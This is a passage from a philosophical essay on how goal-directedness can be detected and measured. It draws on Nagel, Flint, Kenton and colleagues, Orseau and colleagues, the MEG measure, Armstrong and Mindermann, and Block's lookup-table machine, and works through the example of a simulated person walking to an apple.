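The best-known account of what such changes should reveal is in "Teleology Revisited", the philosopher Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the three views Nagel compared. The first is that a process is goal-directed if an agent intends the result, and the second is that it is goal-directed if an internal program controls it. Nagel preferred the third, that goal-directedness is a property a system has because of how its parts are organised. This allowed him to apply the term to people, tadpoles and machines.

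Nagel's two main marks of goal-directedness are plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same outcome by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to internal or external events that would otherwise prevent the outcome. His standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays close to 90 per cent. After a long drink the kidneys remove more water, and after heavy sweating the muscles release more into the blood.

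Starting the simulated person in different corners of the room tests for plasticity, and putting a chair in their way halfway across tests for persistence. A knee-jerk reflex lacks persistence. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recounts that Nagel used the reflex as a counterexample to the program view, because a program controls it but it is not goal-directed.

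Both ideas predate 1977. Nagel drew on the feedback account of Rosenblueth and colleagues and on Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite wrote about plasticity in 1947, and Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* still builds on his version.

Nagel also objected that we cannot see the program that controls an organism, so we must judge its goals by its behaviour. Okasha replies that how we detect something is a different question from what makes it what it is. Likewise, the reruns may be an excellent way to find out that the simulated human has a goal, even if having a goal consists in something about its brain.

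### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, even if someone nudges it on the way. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the ball therefore passes the tests of both persistence and plasticity, as does a pendulum coming to rest, although neither object seems to have a goal. We could say that they do have goals, but Nagel himself conceded that the term "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and be useless.

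Nagel's solution, adapted from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables involved be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The ball does not meet this requirement, because the laws of nature fix the force that returns it once we know how far it has been pushed. For a ball of mass m a small distance r from the bottom of a shallow bowl with radius of curvature R, that force is about mgr/R, where g here is the acceleration due to gravity. No comparable law connects the position of a chair with the direction of a person's next step. The two are related only because the person has working eyes and a brain.

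Bedau argues that this does not work. Gravity and magnetism independently restore a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet below it, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than one without the magnet. Nagel's later version requires that the system's own structure produce the balance between disturbing and restoring forces. His example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed with spinning arms. When the arms are disconnected from the engine, they can take any position at any engine speed. Bedau replies that a ball in a bowl also meets this requirement, because the ball stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl.

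Bedau's own explanation is that the ball's behaviour is of no value to anything. If an animal had a ball-and-bowl organ that helped it to balance, the same movements would be part of a goal-directed system. This fits the apple case well, since eating is normally good for the person. But the view can't require every outcome to be beneficial, because someone who walks over to a poisoned apple is pursuing it just as much. The result also depends on which things have interests of their own, and rerunning the simulation can't settle that.

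Alex Flint (2020) takes the less popular option and includes the ball. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any point in a larger set of starting states, the basin of attraction, even when perturbed along the way. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess is an example, because it still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites the guess partway through. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

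For the simulated human, the target states are all the arrangements of particles in which the apple is in the stomach. The basin contains the far more numerous arrangements with a hungry, healthy person and an apple within reach. Like every basin, it has limits, and the system no longer tends towards the target if the experimenter locks the person in another room or scrambles the brain.

A ball in a valley fits this definition too, but Flint regards optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from changes to its position and speed, but a barrier across the slope would stop it. A capable robot assigned to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier, and the simulated human is like the robot in this respect. Flint also considers whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. A few altered memory cells could send the robot to the top of the valley,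 while no comparably small change would make the ball roll somewhere else. The simulated human can also be redirected, since a short note saying that the apple is wax could send the person to the fruit bowl.

I think this is about as much as we can learn from recovery alone, without considering *why* the system recovers. Flint, for example, counts a growing tree as an optimising system but not as an agent.

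### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that excludes the ball. It defines agents as systems that would adapt how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had changed.

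Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

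and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now change q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. More strikingly, if the cheese stays on the right but p falls to 0.25, the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, and it should set off *away* from the cheese.

The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for example through repeated trials. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, doesn't show whether the mouse was pursuing it. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes to a particular event from changes to the mechanism that produces such events, and look for mechanisms that, when changed, alter how the system chooses.

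We can do the same with the apple. Suppose the experimenter rigs the table so the apple drops out of reach whenever anyone approaches from the front, but not from the side. After a warning or a couple of failures, a hungry person will come from the side. The experimenter has to let one run continue through these attempts, since restarting would erase what the person learned. If the bottom of the bowl is rigged to throw out anything that lands there, the ball will still roll down every time.

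A test for a goal should change the effects of the movement and not its causes. Tilting the bowl sends the ball somewhere else only because it changes the forces that move the ball. Similarly, if someone reshapes the bowl so that its lowest point is further left, the ball rolls left and passes a version of the moved-apple test. A version of the hidden-apple test does distinguish the ball from the simulated human, because the ball rolls to the bottom equally well in the dark.

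Kenton and colleagues also have a way to tell whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop caring how slippery the ice is. Likewise, suppose a friend will bring the apple to wherever the person sits. If the person then takes no interest in whether the path to the table is clear, they wanted to reach the table only in order to eat.

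This is a stricter standard than feedback. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat many trained AI systems the same way. Once training is over and the system's way of choosing is fixed, it generally will not adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different system. The simulated human can learn during the run, so it can meet the definition without counting the process that produced it.

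Kenton and colleagues prove that the method identifies agents correctly only under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option available, which no real person does. Under weaker assumptions, it can still find an agent's decisions but may also report some that are not there. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can give opposite answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller represents the mechanisms as separate variables, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer although goal-directedness is a matter of degree. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since a given system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

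### Where does the human end?

So far "the human" has meant everything inside the skin, but F treats all particles alike and contains no such boundary. The person breathes air in and out, sheds skin and wears clothes. The proposed goal even requires the apple, which starts as part of the surroundings, to end up inside the person.

Flint avoids the difficulty by treating the person, apple and room as a single system that tends towards the target. As Kenton and colleagues note, this leaves open which part of that system is the agent. Fragility does not reliably identify it. The outcome survives most changes to the furniture but not a small cut through the person's brainstem, which suggests that the agent is the fragile part. However, removing the oxygen from the room would also prevent the outcome, and the person could lose a finger without much effect on it.

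The causal method does not determine the boundary either, because someone has to choose the variables first. If the experimenter leaves out the person's decision to walk but includes the movement of the legs, the method will label the leg movement as the decision. If the model leaves out eating, the person may appear to value holding the apple. The number of agents can also change. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common AI training arrangement in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. A detailed model of it contains two agents, while a coarser but still accurate model contains only one.

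Biehl and Virgo (2022) write in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* that before we ask whether a physical system is an agent, we may have to explain how we picked that system out of a universe in which everything interacts. They do not try to solve this problem, and assume a system with inputs, internal states and outputs.

For the simulated human, more reruns can provide some justification for attributing the goal to a particular set of particles. If we copy the particles of the body into a different room with an apple, the person will go after that apple. If we rerun the original room without the body, the apple stays on the table. The tendency to approach apples goes with the body, which is a good reason to attribute it to the body and not to the room. The arm alone would be too small a part to attribute it to, because it would not reach for anything once separated from the brain.

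These tests give only a rough boundary around the person. The person's shirt would move with the body too, and the reruns don't determine whether a breath of air is part of the person before they exhale it. None of the five results depends on whether the shirt or the breath counts as part of the person, so a rough boundary is enough here. It may not be enough when a language model writes in the voice of a character, because either the model or the character could be what has the goal, and there is no physical boundary between them.

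## Can goal-directedness be measured without finding it everywhere?

An observer can choose among the goals that still fit after the reruns by calculating how well each one predicts what the person does. The same calculation can compare a goal with a description that mentions none, such as "the person usually steps right". But someone with enough patience can invent a goal to fit any behaviour, including a stone's, so a useful measure of goal-directedness has to give stones a low score.

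### Ten steps towards an apple

Suppose the apple is to the person's right, and nine of the person's next ten steps go towards it. One description of this is "steps towards the apple with probability 0.9". If that is correct, the probability of the ten observed steps, in the order they occurred, is

0.9^9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387

If the person is stepping at random, with equal chances of left and right, the probability is

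0.5^10 ≈ 0.00098

The walk is about 40 times more probable under the apple description, so it favours that description by about 40 to 1. If each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, this is about 5.3 bits of evidence, or 0.53 bits for each of the ten steps.

This doesn't yet make the apple description probable, because complicated descriptions far outnumber simple ones, and an observer who considers enough of them will find some that fit by luck. A common correction is to halve a description's starting odds for every extra bit it takes to write down. If the apple description takes 10 bits more than "steps at random", the correction divides its odds by 2^10, or 1,024. That leaves odds of about 0.04 to 1, or roughly 26 to 1 in favour of chance. The penalty stays the same as the walk gets longer, but the evidence for the apple description keeps growing if the person goes on taking nine steps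 in ten towards the apple. At that rate, the two descriptions become equally likely after about 19 steps.

A longer walk does nothing to rule out "usually steps right". The apple was on the right, so a person who steps right with probability 0.9, whatever is there, would produce the same ten steps with the same probability. The experimenter has to move the apple. Suppose it is now on the left, and nine of the next ten steps go left. The apple description gives these steps a probability of 0.9^9 × 0.1, as before, but "usually steps right" gives them only 0.1^9 × 0.9. The ratio is

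(0.9 / 0.1)^8 = 9^8 = 43,046,721

or about 43 million to 1, before any penalty for length. Even a 10-bit penalty would leave odds of about 42,000 to 1.

A more careful critic could propose "steps right if the apple is on the right, and left if it is on the left". This mentions no goal and predicts both walks as well as the apple description does. With only two positions for the apple, it is also about as short. But the critic would need more rules to cover the chair, the cupboard and the rubber ball, while "wants to eat the apple" would stay the same length.

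### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into a general method by giving Dennett's physical and intentional stances mathematical counterparts. A device description presents a system as a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, without mentioning a goal. An agent description specifies a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for that function.

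The observer doesn't have to pick the best description of either kind. Instead, the observer averages the predictions of all the device descriptions under consideration, giving more weight to those that seemed more plausible at the start, and does the same for the agent descriptions. Call the probabilities that these two averages give to the observed behaviour M_d and M_g. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

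P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues average over every possible error rate, which also corrects a bias in the calculation for the ten steps. That calculation set the probability of a step towards the apple at 0.9 only after the person had taken nine of the ten steps towards it. With averaging, the ten steps have a probability of 1/110, which reduces the odds against chance from 40 to 1 to about 9 to 1. If the alternative to agency is a person who steps to the right at some unknown fixed rate, averaging over that rate also gives 1/110, so the probability of agency would stay at exactly one half until someone moved the apple.

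They illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws predict its path directly. An observer who described it as "wanting to reach the ground" would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a mechanical one, which would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

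They tested the method by moving a yellow triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the previous move and on what was in the square ahead, which still allows 4^24 (more than 10^14) deterministic rules.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions predicted its moves more than 200 million times better than the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions did better, by about 940 to 1. The triangle then took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and the odds in favour of an agent rose to about 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the odds rose despite the detour because the blue balloon was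 hard to reach.

In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The evidence overwhelmingly favoured the agent descriptions if they allowed for a change of goal, but without that allowance it favoured the device descriptions by about a trillion to 1. The same moves can therefore count strongly for or against agency, depending on which kinds of agent the observer has considered.

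The list of descriptions also matters in two other runs. In one, the triangle turned at every wall, as if it wanted to avoid walls, but the method rated the device descriptions as far more probable than the goal descriptions. The only goals on the list were the four balloon goals, so the experiment did not test "wants to avoid walls". In the other run, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device. Treating the four possible moves as equally likely at every step would have predicted the walk about 20 times better than the device descriptions did on average, but the method can only classify the triangle as an agent or a device.

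To avoid depending on a short list of devices, Orseau and colleagues consider including every possible program as a device, with a weight of 2^(−length). But one of those programs works out the best way to reach a goal and then does it, so a device description can imitate any agent description with a fixed amount of extra program length. That extra length limits how strongly any amount of evidence can favour the agent description.

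Orseau and colleagues suggest that the observer could also penalise programs that take a long time to run, which would count against the imitation. But agent descriptions would then have an unfair advantage, because the method calculates an agent's best actions without counting the time this takes. They warn that everything might look like an agent as a result, and propose a heavier penalty on the length of the goal to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

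### How much does a goal help with prediction?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the probability of agency with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score rises with how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does.

The observer chooses a variable to treat as a decision, such as the direction of a step, and a utility function that the system may be pursuing. The next task is to model how something with that utility function would behave at every level of success. At each level, the model is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that it assumes nothing beyond how well the system does. For a single decision, these models make the probability of option d proportional to

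exp(β × U(d))

Here U(d) is the expected utility of d, and β measures how reliably the system picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. Negative values of β cover systems that do worse than chance. If there are n options, then

MEG = the largest average, over all β, of log p(d) − log(1/n)

where p(d) is the probability that the model gave to the option the system actually took. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

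In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. It scores 0.28 bits, while a mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 1 bit. A person who steps towards the apple with probability 0.9 scores 0.53 bits a step, as in the ten-step walk. Someone who steps right with probability 0.9, wherever the apple is, scores zero if the apple is equally often on each side. If the apple is always on the right, that person also scores 0.53 bits, so the measure can distinguish the two people only if the apple's position varies, as was true for the observer.

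MEG does not change when every utility is multiplied by ten, and it is zero for random behaviour and for behaviour that cannot affect the supposed goal. A person who always steps away from the apple scores as highly as one who always steps towards it, because the apple is equally useful for predicting what each will do. The paper notes that someone who dislikes this could give the person who steps away a negative score.

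The paper also reports MEG measurements in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The goal is in the top right corner, a cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent one square closer to the cliff as it moves. As the agent made more random moves, its MEG fell towards zero. In a second experiment, the goal region grew from one square to four, and the best policy's MEG for reaching it fell, because success is weaker evidence of trying when there are more ways to succeed.

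However, the score stayed high when the algorithm could search for the best-fitting goal. The best policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to be pursuing those squares in particular. A search for the highest-scoring goal can therefore pick one that is too narrow.

To get a positive score under MEG, a goal only has to beat random guessing. Orseau and colleagues set a stricter test by also comparing it with other mechanical rules. Under MEG, a ball rolling in a bowl gets the highest possible score if an observer treats the direction it rolls as its decision and the bottom of the bowl as its goal. The paper suggests that changing the environment, as in the causal tests, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leaves this for later work.

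### Which interpretations are consistent?

Biehl and Virgo ask whether we can interpret a system as an agent without contradiction, even if doing so doesn't improve our predictions. They use a standard problem in which an agent has to choose actions without seeing the full state of the world. To interpret a system as solving it, an observer matches each of the system's internal states to a set of beliefs about the hidden part of the world. As the system receives inputs, those beliefs must change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and its outputs must be the best actions given its beliefs.

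This test needs access to the system's internal states, which the simulation provides. But it is too strict for people, who forget things and often make poor choices, and it does not cover approximate reasoning. It is also very permissive in another way, because the world the system supposedly has beliefs about and the rewards it supposedly wants need not exist outside the interpretation. Under this test, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting.

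*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out a goal-directed interpretation of any system. Even if a theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, there is always some combination of a goal and a believed environment for which that behaviour would be optimal. If the system is deterministic, at least one such combination makes its behaviour the *only* optimal behaviour.

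In the proof, the theorist simply attributes to the system the belief that it must act exactly as it does or permanently lose any chance of success. By this method, even a rolling ball can be described as an agent that believes it must keep rolling. McGregor and colleagues call their result a "no-go theorem" of sorts, and a challenge to any attempt to detect agents from behaviour, including that of Orseau and colleagues. More reruns would not help, since the theorist already knows how every rerun would turn out.

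They doubt that such an attribution would often be useful, but admit that their framework cannot say which of the permitted attributions is better.

### A goal for any behaviour

The same problem arose in a debate about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, anyone whose choices do not maximise expected utility is following a strategy that some other strategy never does worse than and sometimes beats. Some people concluded that advanced AI systems would be goal-directed. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

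U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

For any system, we can construct a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does, so its behaviour always gets the highest possible utility. Even a creature that only twitches maximises a function that rewards those twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion about AI, but the construction is sound.

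Shah's construction shows that asking whether some goal fits a behaviour is a useless test, because some goal always does. It is a much weaker objection to a comparison that takes the length of each description into account. Writing down Shah's function for the simulated human would require stating what the person would do after every possible history. That is already a complete device description, and adding "and the person wants to do all this" makes it slightly longer. The description "wants to eat the apple" predicts much of the same behaviour in a few words.

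Perturbation is a weaker reply because a function constructed from the rule F and the starting state correctly predicts every rerun. Perturbation does work against a function constructed from a single recording, which gives no prediction for a rerun in which the apple has moved.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes another solution, which is to leave the system's own actions out of the variables that a goal can refer to. Without that restriction, every deterministic system would be maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. For the simulated human, the restriction works only if the remaining variables are coarse. If they include the exact position of each foot, the observer can bring back Shah's function by saying that the person wants their feet exactly where they are.

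### Wanting the apple or failing to avoid it

Even after we exclude such artificial goals, we may not be able to infer what the person wants from their behaviour. For example, the simulated human might hate apples but be very bad at avoiding them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that *any* reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They are concerned with machines that would learn what people want by watching them and then act on it.

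Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner produces their actual behaviour regardless, which is a device description under another name. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do, as in Shah's construction, and the planner takes the most rewarding action at each moment. In a third, the person hates doing everything they do and the planner always takes the worst available action.

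They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would call reasonable is longer than these, because it would have to specify the size of each of the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

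If we ignore computing time, mentioning a person's goals cannot make an exact account of everything they would do much shorter. Mentioning a goal can still make a rough account much shorter, as with Dennett's real patterns.

The apple-hater remains a problem even for a rough account. "Wants the apple and gets each step right with probability 0.9" and "wants to avoid the apple and gets each step wrong with probability 0.9" assign the same probability to every walk. The descriptions are also about equally long. Moving the apple doesn't distinguish them, because the person would follow it under either description. Warning the person that the apple is wax doesn't distinguish them either, because someone who reliably gets things wrong can also misuse that information.

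Choosing between them requires normative assumptions, according to Armstrong and Mindermann: assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They add that people must already share such assumptions, because we often agree about what others want.

In the argument about the apple, the definition of goal-directed behaviour already assumes that the goal is the outcome the behaviour tends to bring about. The simulated human's behaviour consistently leads to the apple being eaten, so it is directed at eating the apple, even if the person hates every bite. Their behaviour alone cannot show whether they *want* to eat it.

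### Missing cheese, black holes and other hard cases

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* tests MEG and similar measures on variations of the mouse example. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every route is equally good and random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. MEG scores every behaviour zero because nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese. The paper objects that zero is also the highest score available here, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese.

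They are equal, but only because none of them provides any evidence. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes its score as a measure of evidence, and says a low score does not rule out a goal. Someone searching an empty kitchen for an apple would score zero for eating an apple, however hard they looked. The experimenter could put an apple in one of the cupboards and rerun the simulation, or try a description in which the person falsely believes there is an apple to find.

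A stone described as wanting cheese raises much the same difficulty, because it cannot move and so its only possible behaviour is also its best. With only one option, its MEG is log 1 − log 1, which is zero, and the paper acknowledges that the measure may already handle stones.

The paper then replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will fall into whichever way it moves. If the goal is to end up in the black hole, no choice is better than any other, and the score is again zero. But an observer might also record the direction from which the mouse falls in. A mouse that always goes left would then score highly for the goal of arriving from that side. The paper rightly concludes that the score depends on how the observer models the situation. Changing the situation would still provide some evidence about the mouse's goal. If the mouse kept going left after the experimenter removed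 the black hole, it would be hard to believe that it had cared how it fell in.

A more common problem is deciding how specifically to describe the goal. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might also not go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. The experimenter can often test such alternatives one at a time. Suppose a pear replaces the apple, and the simulated human takes nine of ten steps towards it. This favours "wants fruit" over "wants an apple, and otherwise steps at random" by about 40 to 1.

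Some alternatives will always be untested, such as "wants the apple, except on 29 February". The penalty for length deals with most of these. If the exception takes 10 bits to write down, the longer goal starts out about 1,000 times less likely than the simpler one. But neither the penalty nor more reruns can make a vague goal precise. In the paper's example, a mouse has the goal of obtaining cheese, and whether gaining the legal rights to the cheese would achieve that goal depends on what "obtain" means.

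The paper also adds a second mouse, which competes with the first for the cheese. If one mouse moves away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each mouse depends on what the other will do, and the causal models behind MEG do not allow such loops. Other methods allow them but quickly come to require too much computation. Two hungry people in the simulated room would present the same difficulty. The difficulty of calculating MEG is a serious practical limit, but it does not make the people's behaviour any less goal-directed.

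### What depends on the observer?

From these cases, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The paper accepts the measures as practical tools, as long as people who use them are open about their assumptions.

One of those assumptions is the language the observer uses for descriptions. In a language with words for apples and hands, "wants to eat the apple" might take 10 bits more than "steps at random". In a language that can refer only to particles, it might take thousands more. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which their favourite explanation is a single symbol. The difference in description length between any two languages has a fixed limit, but that limit can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages chosen.

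An observer can avoid the worst abuses by fixing the language before looking at the behaviour. If that language makes the apple description longer than its rivals, further evidence will eventually outweigh the penalty. Suppose the apple description is 1,000 bits longer. It gains 0.53 bits a step over chance, so the person would need to take about 1,900 steps to make up the difference. Against "usually steps right", it gains about 25 bits from each ten-step walk with the apple on the left, so 40 such walks would be enough. Two observers with different languages can therefore disagree at first and still reach the same conclusion.

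This works only when the descriptions make different predictions. The observer must also choose which variables to record and which rival descriptions to consider, as the triangle example shows. Once observers agree on those choices and on a description language, the score depends on what the system does, not on who calculates it. No ordinary choice of variables would make a stone's fall look like the pursuit of an apple.

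Agreeing on all of this would still leave open whether internal structure matters. MEG and the method of Orseau and colleagues both base their scores on how a system responds to its surroundings. If the Martians made their remote-controlled puppet walk to the apple exactly as a hungry person would in every rerun, the puppet and the person would get the same score.

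## Does it matter what produces the behaviour?

The Martians' puppet is an imperfect test of the claim that behaviour suffices, because a Martian is still deciding where it goes. Anyone who thinks goal-directed behaviour must come from an agent can say that the agent is the Martian at the controls. A better test would be a body that goes after apples exactly as a person does while nobody, inside it or elsewhere, is deciding anything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could drive such a body with only a little adaptation.

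### A body without a brain

Block's machine holds typed conversations. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To keep the personality consistent, the programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

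Block then extends the idea to a robot. He argues that sufficiently fine rounding of the signals from its senses would not affect its behaviour, and that in any case nobody would deny that a Martian could think just because its eyes delivered pictures in black and white dots. With rounded signals, a body can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each.

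In the apple example, suppose we keep the simulated body but replace its brain with a lookup table. Each entry lists one possible history of the signals that have reached the brain since the run began, including sight, touch and hunger, and the signals to send to the muscles next. To fill in an entry, someone runs the original simulation, feeds the brain that history and records what it sends to the muscles. If F includes random draws, they use the same random numbers every time. Once the table is complete, a simple device looks up the current history at every step and sends the muscles the signals listed there.

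Each entry in the lookup table has to cover a whole history, not just the present view. Someone who saw the apple go into the cupboard will open the cupboard, while someone who did not will go to the empty plate, even if both are facing the same closed door. A person distinguishes these cases by remembering what happened, and the table does so by having a separate entry for each.

This lookup body therefore behaves as the person does in every rerun. If the experimenter moves the apple to the windowsill, the signals from the eyes change, and the matching entry sends the body there. It walks round the chair, puts down the rubber ball and ignores the apple after a large lunch. If the apple drops out of reach whenever anyone approaches from the front, the body fails twice and then comes from the side, because the entry for a history with two failures sends it that way. So it even passes the test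 of Kenton and colleagues, who look for systems that act differently when their actions have different effects.

Block holds that such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means the capacity for thought or reason, not cleverness. His reason is that the machine only matches strings and reads out the next item, which is the most elementary sort of information processing. He admits he cannot say exactly what richer processing would require, though he suspects it involves general principles of learning and problem solving. He does not think he has to say, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

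Block calls his view psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He excludes only one way of producing the behaviour, and the processing does not have to resemble ours. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work differently, as if an engineer had made a different choice at every stage of the design. He says that denying them intelligence would be crude chauvinism.

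### Could the lookup table exist?

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a thing. Give the body a single crude eye that delivers ten pictures a second, each made of 100 by 100 dots that are either black or white. There are 2^10,000 possible pictures. A ten-second walk contains 100 of them, so the number of possible histories is

(2^10,000)^100 = 2^1,000,000 ≈ 10^301,030

Block's rough figure for an hour of conversation is 10^1,500, which is impossibly large given that the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

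Block answers that behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that one logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim. He is right, so the size of the lookup table does not save the claim that behaviour suffices for intelligence if it is meant as a definition. Size is relevant to the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of what is inside. A real device that copes with any arrangement of chairs and cupboards cannot be reading from a complete list, so it must be working out its movements more economically. Dennett makes this inference from rich behaviour to economical organisation, and a physically impossible machine does not weaken it.

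Dennett also proposed defining a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly to whatever happens and avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of the task multiplies the resources it needs. Block replies that this definition concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He adds that the condition may exclude humans too, since our brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to get by.

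A critic could also object that a lookup body runs out of entries. One with ten seconds of entries stops in the eleventh second, so it does not behave the same as a person. But people also stop eventually, and a longer list could cover a whole lifetime. The critic may insist that a person *would* carry on if given endless life and memory. Block observes that this claim requires separating a person's memory from the mechanisms that use it, which means describing what is inside the person.

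### Where the entries came from

Another reply is that the lookup body's goal is real but second-hand. When it steps round the chair, it repeats what a simulated person with a complete brain did in the same situation, and that person wanted the apple. Block similarly says that if his own machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. A machine with general methods for learning could produce answers that nobody had put in, so this reasoning does not imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers.

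Block distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question before answering, whereas no signal from the judge reaches the programmers. The lookup body differs from the Martians' puppet in the same way. The Martians have to see where the apple is today, but whoever filled in the lookup body's entries does not, and may have died long ago.

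This explains why the lookup body is so convincing, but it does not defend the claim that behaviour suffices. Anyone who says the goal belonged to the recorded person is already considering how the behaviour came about. Block also imagines a machine with all the same entries that comes together by cosmic accident, so that no programmer or recorded person ever had the goal. Its behaviour is the same, and he thinks it would be just as unintelligent because its processing is just as simple.

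In the same paper, Block discusses a machine very similar to the simulated human. It calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and uses the result to control a robot that does whatever you would do. He writes that when you would be doing philosophy, the machine is computing trajectories to mimic you, not doing philosophy. He would therefore reject the fourth premise of the argument about the apple. But he describes the machine only as arguably unintelligent, and says he has no space to argue the case properly. His objection to the lookup table does not apply to this machine, because simulated neurons affect one another in the same pattern as real ones, whereas the entries in a lookup table do not affect one another.

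### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* seems to make a similar point with a machine that anyone could build. The robot fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue, so most people watching it would say it was trying to rid the world of blue things.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot shoots the hologram on every visit and never touches the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot does nothing to prevent this and then shoots yellow things. Alexander also gives it a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches the module how projectors work, but the robot keeps shooting the hologram because nothing in the program connects the module to the laser. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If a government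 department built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, attacking them was the department's goal, not the robot's.

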